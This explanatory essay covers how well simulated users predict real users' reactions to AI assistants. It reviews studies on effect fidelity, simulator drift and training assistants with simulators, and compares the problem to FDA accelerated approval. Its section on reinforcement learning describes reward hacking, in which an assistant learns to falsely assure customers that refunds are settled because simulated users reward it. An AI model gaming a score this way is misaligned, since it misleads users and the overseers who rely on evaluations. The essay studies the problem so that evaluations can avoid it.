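Suppose that a simulator favours some styles of assistant more than people do, and that the resulting errors in the measured difference between two assistants are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If one assistant is really 10 points better than the other, the simulator will rank them wrongly less than once in 2,000 comparisons. If the real difference is 1 point, it will rank them wrongly 37 percent of the time. Running more conversations won't reduce these errors, because they come from the simulator's bias and not from chance. A simulator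 could therefore rank very different models almost perfectly but do little better than chance on the shop's choice between similar ones.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that two versions of one assistant have much the same style. The simulator's scores for both may therefore be off by nearly the same amount, and most of the error would cancel when the two are compared. If the typical error shrank from 3 points to 0.3, in proportion to the real difference, the simulator would be as reliable for small changes as for large ones.

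Whether simulated users predict how a change will perform with people depends on what the change affects. A simulator that is too patient will misjudge a version that asks more questions, even if the versions are otherwise similar, but it may be adequate for judging a correction to the returns policy. Rankings of very different models can't distinguish these cases, so the evidence for trial-level surrogacy has to come from changes like the one under consideration. Without that evidence, a developer can at least check whether simulated users react to the relevant behaviour as people do.

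### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Developers more often check whether simulated users resemble real ones. This tests level fidelity, and it can favour a simulator that gets the effect of a change wrong. Suppose 50 percent of real customers are satisfied with the old version and 53 percent with the new one. A simulator that predicts 51 percent for both versions would score better on this test than one that predicts 60 and 63 percent, even though only the second correctly predicts the 3-point increase.

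| | Old version | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| Simulator A | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| Simulator B | 52% | 51% | −1 |

Simulator A is 10 points too high on both versions, but it gets the effect exactly right because equal errors cancel in the difference between the versions. Simulator B is within 2 points of real customers on both versions but gets the direction of the effect wrong. Even small errors can reverse an effect when they have opposite signs.

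Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this matters in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or nothing. Participants then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could do a tedious task to have trees planted. Three language models received each participant's profile and the message, if any, and predicted that person's answers.

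The models predicted individuals' scores about as well as two ordinary regression models, missing by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, about twice the regressions' 4.4. In countries where the models predicted individual scores more accurately, their estimates of the effects were barely more accurate. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

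Li and Ji also tried to improve the simulation as a developer might. They compared several prompts using only people from the control group, and chose two based only on how closely the simulated answers matched real ones. In the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, they showed the model real answers from six similar people. This prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. In the other prompt, they asked the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and behaviour. This made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

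The refund shop would be in the same position if it adjusted its simulated customers until they matched transcripts from the current assistant. Those transcripts contain no reactions to the new version, so the shop could make its simulator more realistic without noticing that its estimate of the new version's effect had become worse.

The errors seem to have arisen partly because the models inferred behaviour from attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with effort on the tree-planting task. The correlation was 0.39 in one model's basic simulation and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Simulated customers may similarly act on what they say more consistently than real customers, who can praise a service and then stop using it.

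These results come from small, older models answering surveys about one subject, and conversations with an assistant may be different. Two further climate experiments with 20,785 people gave similar results. Simulated effects improved with the second prompt, and the study does not show that realism always makes them worse. But checking only for realism gives little evidence about effects.

### When the assistant disagrees

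*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) measured effect fidelity in conversations with assistants. Huang searched the real ChatGPT conversations in WildChat for places where a user stated an opinion and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether each real and simulated message pushed back, for example by doubting the assistant or insisting on the original opinion.

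Among people who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. Huang summarises such results with the stance gap,

D = Δ_sim − Δ_real,

where each Δ is the rate of pushback after a challenge minus the rate after an endorsement. For Luna, D was −0.12, with an interval from −0.17 to −0.08.

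Other simulators did respond to the assistant's stance. The last column of the table gives people's change on the conversations used for that simulator.

| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Change (points) | People's change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 |
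| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more than twice as often as people, so a check that compared only the rate of pushback would reject it in favour of Luna. But unlike Luna, it reacted to a challenge. The results for the Claude models come from only about 200 conversations, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

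Showing Luna examples of real users' replies to similar challenges or endorsements lowered its overall rate of pushback to about 24 percent, closer to people's. The rate still hardly differed between challenges and endorsements, so the examples improved level fidelity but not effect fidelity.

Luna's pushback depended much more than people's on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back after 16.2 percent of the endorsements that a language model judged correct and 58.1 percent of those it judged incorrect. People pushed back after 7.2 and 12.2 percent, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed part of the reasoning. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

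Simulated users could make an assistant look safer than it is if they correct mistakes that real users wouldn't notice. For example, a customer might wrongly believe that a shop's guarantee covers a kettle she dropped, and the shop's refund assistant might wrongly agree. A simulated customer might correct the assistant and give it a chance to recover, but a real customer would have no reason to object until the shop turned down her claim.

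The size of Luna's failure depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2 percent of its messages said that the assistant had misunderstood, often beginning with "I meant", and Huang's main analysis didn't count these as pushback. An AI reader examined 40 of them and found that the user was insisting on the original request in about half. Counting that share as pushback would shrink the stance gap to between −0.08 and −0.05. Counting all of them would remove the gap, giving a D of +0.03 with an interval that includes zero. Under either definition, Luna still reacted to correctness far more than people did.

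Language models also did all the labelling, and the main judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the simulators being tested. D was negative with both the main judge and Claude Opus 5.5, but +0.02 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 100 conversations. People and simulators replied to the same conversations, which makes the comparison between them fairer. However, the assistant's challenges were not randomly assigned, so the 12-point difference among people may partly reflect the kinds of opinion that assistants challenge. The main analysis also leaves out people who stopped replying, which they did slightly more often after a challenge.

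A randomised version of this experiment would settle much of the doubt. For now, the differences between simulators support Huang's advice to measure each one's sensitivity. A shop can't assume that its simulated customers will react to a blunter refusal just because another shop's did.

### When the simulated user becomes someone else

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated user often doesn't stay the same person across tests of two versions of an assistant. A short description leaves most of the user's traits open, and a language model fills them in from everything it has read so far, including what the assistant wrote. If so, experiments with simulated users often lack a major advantage they seem to have over trials with people, which is that the same person can meet both versions.

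In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The first coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the simulator continues as a serious athlete, since people who have such conversations are usually athletes. The second coach speaks more generally, and the simulator becomes someone less active. If the less active man is more satisfied than the athlete, the second coach may be better, or the less active man may just be easier to please.

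Let A be the version of the assistant, L the description that the developer wrote, X the traits it leaves open, and Y the outcome. The average outcome in a simulated experiment is

E[Y | A, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A, L).

In a randomised trial with people, the second factor would be P(X = x | L), because versions are assigned at random and nobody's past depends on the version they get. In the simulation, this factor can change with A. When it does, the experiment compares different simulated people as well as different assistants, as an observational study does when patients choose their own treatment.

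Suppose that 80 percent of patient customers and 40 percent of impatient ones are satisfied with the refund assistant, whichever version they get. The old version writes formally, and the simulator plays an impatient customer in half of its conversations. The new version is chattier, and the simulator plays an impatient customer in only 30 percent. Satisfaction rises from

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent

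to

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 percent.

The new version appears to be 8 points better, although it would make no difference to any real customer.

A real customer's mood can also improve when an assistant is friendly, and the shop would want to count that as an effect of the new version. The problem arises with traits that the assistant could not have changed, such as how much the customer knew about kettles before the conversation started. Lin and colleagues use such traits as a check, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about something the assistant can't have affected, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers under the two versions. The total variation distance measures how far the two sets of answers differ:

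TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|.

If 30 percent of simulated customers say they have shopped there before when talking to the old version, and 50 percent when talking to the new one, the distance is 0.2. Some distance will appear by chance when there are few conversations.

The researchers tried this with six models. In some experiments, simulated users answered opinion surveys after reading a leading statement. In others, they talked to an assistant instructed to speak well or badly of a particular book or film. Most of the models drifted substantially. In the film experiment, the two models that the researchers expected to be worst at inferring a person from context drifted very little, which fits their explanation and suggests that a more capable simulator may drift more.

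Their remedy is to fill in the missing traits before the experiment. They ask simulated users about relevant traits under both versions, randomly pick one set of answers for each user, and add it to the user description used with both versions. In the surveys, drift fell for all the models by the end. With the book and film assistants, it fell for many models and barely changed for others, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

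Adding region, income, education and marital status, traits that developers typically give simulated users, sometimes increased the drift at first. Questions about the subject of the experiment worked better. For the refund assistant, this would mean specifying how patient the customer is, how often she has returned things, and what she knows about the shop's policy.

As the researchers added traits, the estimated effects of the statements and assistants changed and then stabilized. This is good evidence that drift had distorted the first estimates. It doesn't show that the later estimates were right, because the experiments included no real people's reactions to compare them with.

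Any developer can run this check by adding one question to the end of each simulated conversation. If customers' histories differ between the two versions, the comparison is flawed. If they don't, the simulator may still have changed a trait that nobody asked about. In the book experiment, questions about demographics sometimes showed little drift while the estimated effect was still changing.

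## What happens when assistants are trained on simulated users

When the refund shop tests a new version on simulated customers, the score only helps staff decide whether to keep a version they have already written. In training by reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program has the assistant hold thousands of simulated conversations, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the assistant tends to pick up whatever raises the score, including habits that work only on the simulator.

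This can break a link between score and outcome that held for hand-written versions. Suppose a language model rates the shop's simulated conversations, and two habits of the assistant matter: how carefully it checks a claim and how firmly it assures the customer that everything is settled. An extra unit of care adds 1 point to the score and 1 point to the share of real customers who get what they want. An extra unit of assurance adds 2 points to the score, because simulated customers thank the assistant and leave. But it costs 1 point with real customers, some of whom believe the assurance and don't notice that their refund has failed. If c and a are the changes in care and assurance, then

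change in score = c + 2a

change in outcome = c − a.

Staff who write new versions mostly vary the assistant's care, which adds one point per unit to both the score and the outcome. Each unit of assurance adds two points to the score but takes one from the outcome. If the standard deviation of care across past versions was ten times that of assurance, and the two were unrelated, the trial-level R² would be about 0.91, and the score would look like an excellent surrogate. But if training changes each habit in proportion to its effect on the score, it adds two units of assurance for every unit of care. The score then rises by 1 + 4 = 5 points, while the outcome changes by 1 − 2 = −1. The shop's record of past versions was accurate, but hardly any of them had the assurance that training added.

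Training an assistant on simulated users is a search for behavior that scores well, and it can exploit weaknesses in both the simulated user and the judge. A developer who writes a hundred prompts and keeps the highest scorer is doing a less thorough version of the same search. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew suggests that real users' approval has similar weaknesses.

### The same training with different simulators

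Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring rubric and training method, changing only the simulator. All four of the main simulators used the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

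Three of the simulators were role-played. The basic one wrote the whole user side from a summary of what the user wanted. It had instructions to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes, taken from *CollabLLM* (2025), an earlier project that trained assistants to collaborate. The second began with a real user's first message and role-played the rest. The third did the same but added personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. Suh and colleagues made the fine-tuned simulator by training the model further on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Its conversations also began with real first messages.

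Each training conversation had at most five user messages, and the assistant replied to each. Two language models then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges saw the summary of the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer the goal from the conversation. A single training run used around 100,000 simulated conversations.

### What people preferred

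Training on the basic role-played simulator appeared to work very well. The assistant's average reward with that simulator as the user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

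| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against trained on role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

The large gain in reward from role-played training therefore produced no detectable gain with people. The interval still includes a small benefit, and a separate test, WildBench, suggests there was one. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. The assistant wrote only the last reply in each, and three language models checked that reply against a list of requirements for the conversation.

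| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real first messages account for part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage. It led the basic role-played simulator by 7.9 points, and adding real first messages to the role-play closed 3.0 points of that gap. The study with people included only the basic role-play, so some of the 57.3 percent win rate may also be due to the first messages. Role-play with real first messages and personas might have done better with people.

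The gap between the fine-tuned and basic simulators also depended on the task. It was largest for creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). Suh and colleagues found no significant difference for maths or coding. They suggest that success at maths and coding depends mostly on finding a correct answer, whereas a writing assistant has to work out what the user wants during the conversation. All the participants did writing tasks, so the results with people probably overstate how much the simulator matters for assistants in general.

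Building the simulator on a larger model improved the resulting assistant more clearly when the simulator was fine-tuned than when it was role-played. Assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the requirements. With persona-based role-play, replacing the original 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the figure from 57.7 to 59.2 percent, which was not a significant gain. Size may still help role-play a little, since in a comparison of two newer models of the same generation, the assistant trained with the larger one won 53.3 percent of the time, with an interval from about 50.6 to 56.0.

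Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies within real WildChat conversations. On WildBench it met 61.0 percent of the requirements, about the same as the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, where the task is also to write one reply in an existing conversation. Still, training with role-played users gave worse results on this test than training without a simulator. Nobody compared the simulator-free assistant with the others in tests with real people.

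The refund shop should be careful about applying these results to its own assistant. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with only 3 billion parameters, and a repeat with 1.5 billion produced the same ranking on WildBench. A much stronger assistant may have less to learn from either kind of simulator. The conversations were short and in English. After each choice, both assistants continued from the preferred reply, so participants never compared two whole conversations.

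Preference is also only a proxy for benefit. One participant preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator because its answer had "obvious sections with bolded headlines", but this formatting may or may not have led to a better personal statement.

### Testing with a simulator the assistant has never met

A developer can look for this kind of failure without recruiting anyone, by testing the trained assistant with a different simulator. Suh and colleagues did this with all their simulators and another they had fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

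| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained on basic role-play | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-played user. When tested with either fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play loses about 40 percent of its gain, while the other keeps all of it. A developer who tested only with the basic role-played user would miss this difference.

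Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator with one trained on role-play after a real first message. The gap between the two assistants grew over the conversation when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the user was role-played. A test of only one or two turns could therefore miss much of the problem.

This test is better at exposing gains that won't carry over to people than at confirming ones that will. Even with the fine-tuned users, the assistant trained on basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no detectable preference between them. One possible reason is that the rewards in this test seem to come from the same two judges used in training, so the assistant may have learned what those judges score highly. Changing the simulator doesn't reveal this problem if the judges stay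 the same.

Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer simulators. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their fine-tuned MIMESIS-9B, then tested both on eight kinds of task with nine other simulators. The agent trained on MIMESIS-9B scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. It scored 4 points higher even with GPT-5.6, which is presumably much more like GPT-5.5 than like MIMESIS-9B. These results are good evidence that its training carried over to other simulators, but the comparison involved no people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise compares small assistants trained on different simulators, using a language model to judge their answers on WildBench.

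### A role-played simulator that did help people

Training on simulated users can work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions before prompting an image generator. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the user. It had the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked.

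The assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, then wrote its own description of the picture. Its reward was

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details,

and a language model checked each detail with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car was red. Training raised the share recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When the researchers allowed no questions, the trained and untrained assistants recovered 13.6 and 14.8 percent, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions and hadn't merely become better at guessing.

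M R and colleagues then tested the trained assistant in a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, described it in their own words, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained assistant and three times with the untrained one. The researchers used an AI model to measure how similar the final picture was to the photograph.

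| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity from the questions | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |

The trained assistant achieved almost twice the improvement with fewer questions and in less time, though its questions were longer and participants wrote longer answers. M R and colleagues note that an earlier project, UserRL, tested its assistant with only five people, so this study is much stronger evidence that training on role-play can carry over to real users.

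The kind of reward probably helps explain why success with simulated users carried over to people here. The assistant earned its reward by obtaining facts that the researchers had fixed in advance, and the simulated user only had to report them accurately, as people looking at a photograph can. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the reward was a judge's impression of a whole conversation, which gave the assistant more ways to score well without being more useful. The two studies also used different assistants and tasks, so this explanation is a guess. M R and colleagues also did not train an assistant on a fine-tuned simulator, and doing so might have worked even better.

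For the refund shop, learning to ask for a missing order number is like the picture task, because the customer knows the answer and the shop can check it. Learning to refuse a refund is more like helping with a personal statement, because the right approach depends on how customers react, and a role-played customer may react quite differently from a real one.

The outcome measure was again a surrogate, since similarity scores don't show whether participants were happier with the picture. The average difference of 0.0075 may also be hard to see. Participants had the goal in front of them throughout, whereas someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not know how to answer a question about the background.

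### Why UserLM scores poorly on τ-bench

Suh and colleagues found an advantage for fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with the τ-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues. In that comparison, the fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, while a role-played GPT-4o scored 71.2. Yet Suh and colleagues built their simulator in much the same way as UserLM-8B.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced UserLM, a model trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It also learned when to end a conversation. It received only a general summary of the user's goal, because a simulator with every detail in its instructions tends to repeat them.

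In open-ended chat, UserLM-8B resembled people far more than GPT-4o did. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average score of 80 for seeming human-written, compared with 90 for real users and 3 for GPT-4o. On a 0-to-100 measure combining precision and recall, UserLM-8B scored 63.5 for ending conversations where the real users had, and GPT-4o scored 1.4.

The two findings concern different models doing different jobs.

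| | UserLM-8B on τ-bench | Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
| Task | Customer service with detailed hidden instructions | Open-ended chat with a short summary of the goal |
| Measure | Resemblance to participants | Quality of the assistant trained on it |

The task is probably the most important difference. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and conditional preferences, and UserLM's training included little of this. Zhou and colleagues also think it has trouble following complex role-play instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for similar reasons, and suggest training simulators on conversations from each specialised setting. Fine-tuning itself is not the obstacle, since the later fine-tuned simulators OSim-8B and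 MIMESIS-9B came closer to people on τ-bench than leading general models did.

UserLM also shows why a harder simulator isn't necessarily more accurate. When Naous and colleagues simulated users with maths and programming problems, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6 percent with GPT-4o playing the user and 57.4 percent with UserLM. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM also added requirements that weren't in the original problem at a rate of 43.8 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for GPT-4o. Some were harmless, such as a name for the function, but others forbade the assistant from using standard tools. The lower score may therefore partly reflect harder problems.

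### Judging a simulator by resemblance or by results

To measure its assistant, the refund shop needs simulated customers who respond to a change as real customers do. If the shop uses a simulator to train the assistant, the best evidence about the simulator is how well the resulting assistant serves real people, and the simulator's resemblance to real customers is only indirect evidence.

Suh and colleagues checked how well nine measures of resemblance matched the WildBench results of the assistants they trained. Similarity of meaning, message length and ending conversations at the right time broadly matched, while average word length and capitalisation did not. This is weak evidence for any particular measure, because the study included at most eight simulators of two very different kinds, fine-tuned and role-played. Any measure that separates the two kinds will seem to predict the results,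 even if it doesn't show which of two fine-tuned simulators is better.

Judging simulators by the assistants trained on them takes far more computation than checking how closely they resemble real users. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs took about 600 hours of processor time on specialised chips before any participant saw the assistant. A developer with ten candidate simulators could reasonably use resemblance to discard those that forget their role or never end a conversation, then train assistants on the remaining few.

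Even a successful simulator can become unreliable as the assistant trains with it. A fine-tuned simulator learns from people's replies to older assistants, so it has no examples of how people respond to habits the new assistant develops. Suh and colleagues suggest either starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, or collecting new conversations with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator. With short runs, however, the assistant may not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes several turns later.

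Making a simulator more realistic in one respect may not help either. M R and colleagues also trained an assistant on simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. When they tested it with equally impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9 percent of the hidden details, compared with 69.1 percent for the assistant trained on endlessly patient users.

The simulated users also lost patience differently from real people. The program decided at random how many questions each user would answer, regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants stopped about two questions sooner with the better assistant. M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough, and suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing. Longer questions may also have tired people out, and the study can't separate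 the two explanations.

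## Deciding on release from simulated evidence, and checking afterwards

A developer usually has to decide on a release without knowing how well gains in simulation carry over to people. Drug regulators face the same problem when a treatment improves an unvalidated surrogate. Waiting for proof can keep a good drug from some patients, but approving early can expose others to a useless or harmful one. In the United States, a formal compromise lets a company sell the drug while it gathers the missing evidence.

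### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. A drug for a serious condition can qualify if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Validated surrogates such as blood pressure, which can support ordinary approval, must meet a higher standard. In return for accelerated approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial. The original rules let the FDA withdraw a drug if the company did not pursue this trial with due diligence (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025).

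Many companies fell behind anyway. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 government report that found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. When the maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, contested its withdrawal, the process took 30 months.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants this approval (Conti, 2025). Patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctor, so a trial that starts late may never recruit enough of them. Companies must also report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw drugs through a faster procedure. It used this procedure to withdraw the cancer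 drug Pepaxto in seven months, including the maker's appeal.

Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer approvals withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. In September 2026 the FDA withdrew lurbinectedin's approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026). That month it also withdrew approval of adagrasib plus cetuximab for a type of colorectal cancer, after the combination had failed to improve either overall survival or progression-free survival (OncLive, *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab in Previously Treated, KRAS G12C–Mutated*, 2026). The FDA continues to grant accelerated approval to new drugs, including camizestrant for breast cancer, also in September (The Cancer Letter,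 *FDA grants accelerated approval to camizestrant combination for HR+ metastatic breast cancer*, 2026).

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer, in combination with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* reports that the approval rested on a single trial, E2100. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with the combination and 5.9 months with paclitaxel alone, but overall survival was similar. *Targeting Angiogenesis in Breast Cancer* gives overall survival medians of 25.2 and 26.7 months, a difference that chance could explain.

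The FDA required the final results of two placebo-controlled trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, which were already under way, as *Blocking Tumoral Angiogenesis VEGF/VEGFR Pathway* notes. Both found much smaller gains in progression-free survival. According to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*, the gain was 1.9 months in AVADO and either 1.2 or 2.9 months in RIBBON-1, depending on the chemotherapy. Neither trial found a gain in overall survival. (Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the later trials showed no benefit in progression-free survival either, but reviews of the trials contradict this.)

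An FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 1 in 2010 to remove Avastin's approval for breast cancer. The decision split cancer doctors "down the middle", according to *Progression-free or overall… That is the question…* (Gupta, 2010). The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, the committee voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, R&D World reports, and FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval that November. She concluded that nobody had shown the drug to be safe and effective for breast cancer, and that women taking it risked life-threatening side effects. It stayed on the market for several other cancers. The withdrawal came three years and nine months after the approval, according to the dates in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011).

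One reason for the disappointment is that E2100 probably overstated the effect on the surrogate. The investigators stopped it early, after an interim analysis with 65 percent of the planned events, and trials stopped early for a good result tend to exaggerate it. In MERiDiAN, a later trial of the same combination, the gain was about two months, down from about six in E2100. Patients on the combination went a median of 11.0 months without progression, much as in E2100, but those on paclitaxel alone went 8.8 months.

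It is less clear why even this gain did not lengthen lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point to deaths that the treatment caused. Later use of bevacizumab in the comparison groups could also have hidden a real benefit. *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* reports that 40 percent of the patients in AVADO received it as a second treatment. However, patients in E2100 were not allowed to switch, and that trial found no clear survival gain either.

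### What early access has delivered

The case for early access is strong for people with advanced cancer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median wait of 3.1 years for full approval among cancer approvals that the FDA later confirmed. Many patients would not have lived that long. Accelerated approval also gave patients early access to antiretroviral drugs for HIV and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

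In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) checked what became of 90 approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, each for one drug in one use. By late November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 were off the market, and 23 still awaited confirmation. Trials had shown longer overall survival for 27 of the 90 and no such benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown.

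Regular approval therefore doesn't mean that a drug extends life. Only 25 of the 51 converted approvals had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogates again. Some of those drugs may still help. A trial can miss a survival benefit if it is too small or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug, and patients may also value a longer time before the cancer grows. But a confirmatory trial that measures another surrogate still doesn't show whether the drug extends life.

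Naci and colleagues also estimated how early access affected patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received these drugs early and gained roughly 76,000 years of life, or about five months each on average. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of the total, while 41 produced no gain and four produced a loss. The extra spending came to $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly treat as good value.

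Among the breast cancer approvals, those with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, and those without one took 36.4 months, so patients could use the less helpful drugs for longer before a decision was made. Delays remain common after the 2022 reform. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still under verification were past the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

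Regulators can also accept too small an effect on the surrogate. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for boys with a muscle-wasting disease that leaves them with almost no dystrophin, a muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10 percent of its normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely, but in the trials it stayed below 1 percent. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

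Accelerated approval is meant for people who may die or suffer irreversible harm while they wait. Customers of the refund shop lose little if an experiment delays a better assistant by two weeks, so the shop has much less reason to release on surrogate evidence alone. Its main reason is that it cannot afford a large experiment for every change.

### A rule with three outcomes

Schultzberg proposes a rule for deciding which changes need a test with people. The developer first chooses an acceptable risk of error, say 10 percent. For a new change with a measured gain of x on the offline test, the rule is

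release if P(real effect ≤ 0 | x) ≤ 10%

reject if P(real effect > 0 | x) ≤ 10%

test with people otherwise.

The probabilities come from the developer's record of past changes of the same kind, after the correction for noise. Schultzberg uses the same figures as in his example of how noise hides a relation, with a true R² of 0.6 and a standard error of 1 point for the new score. Past changes raised the score by 0.5 points on average and the share of customers with a lasting solution by 0.05 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction of the real effect is

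0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

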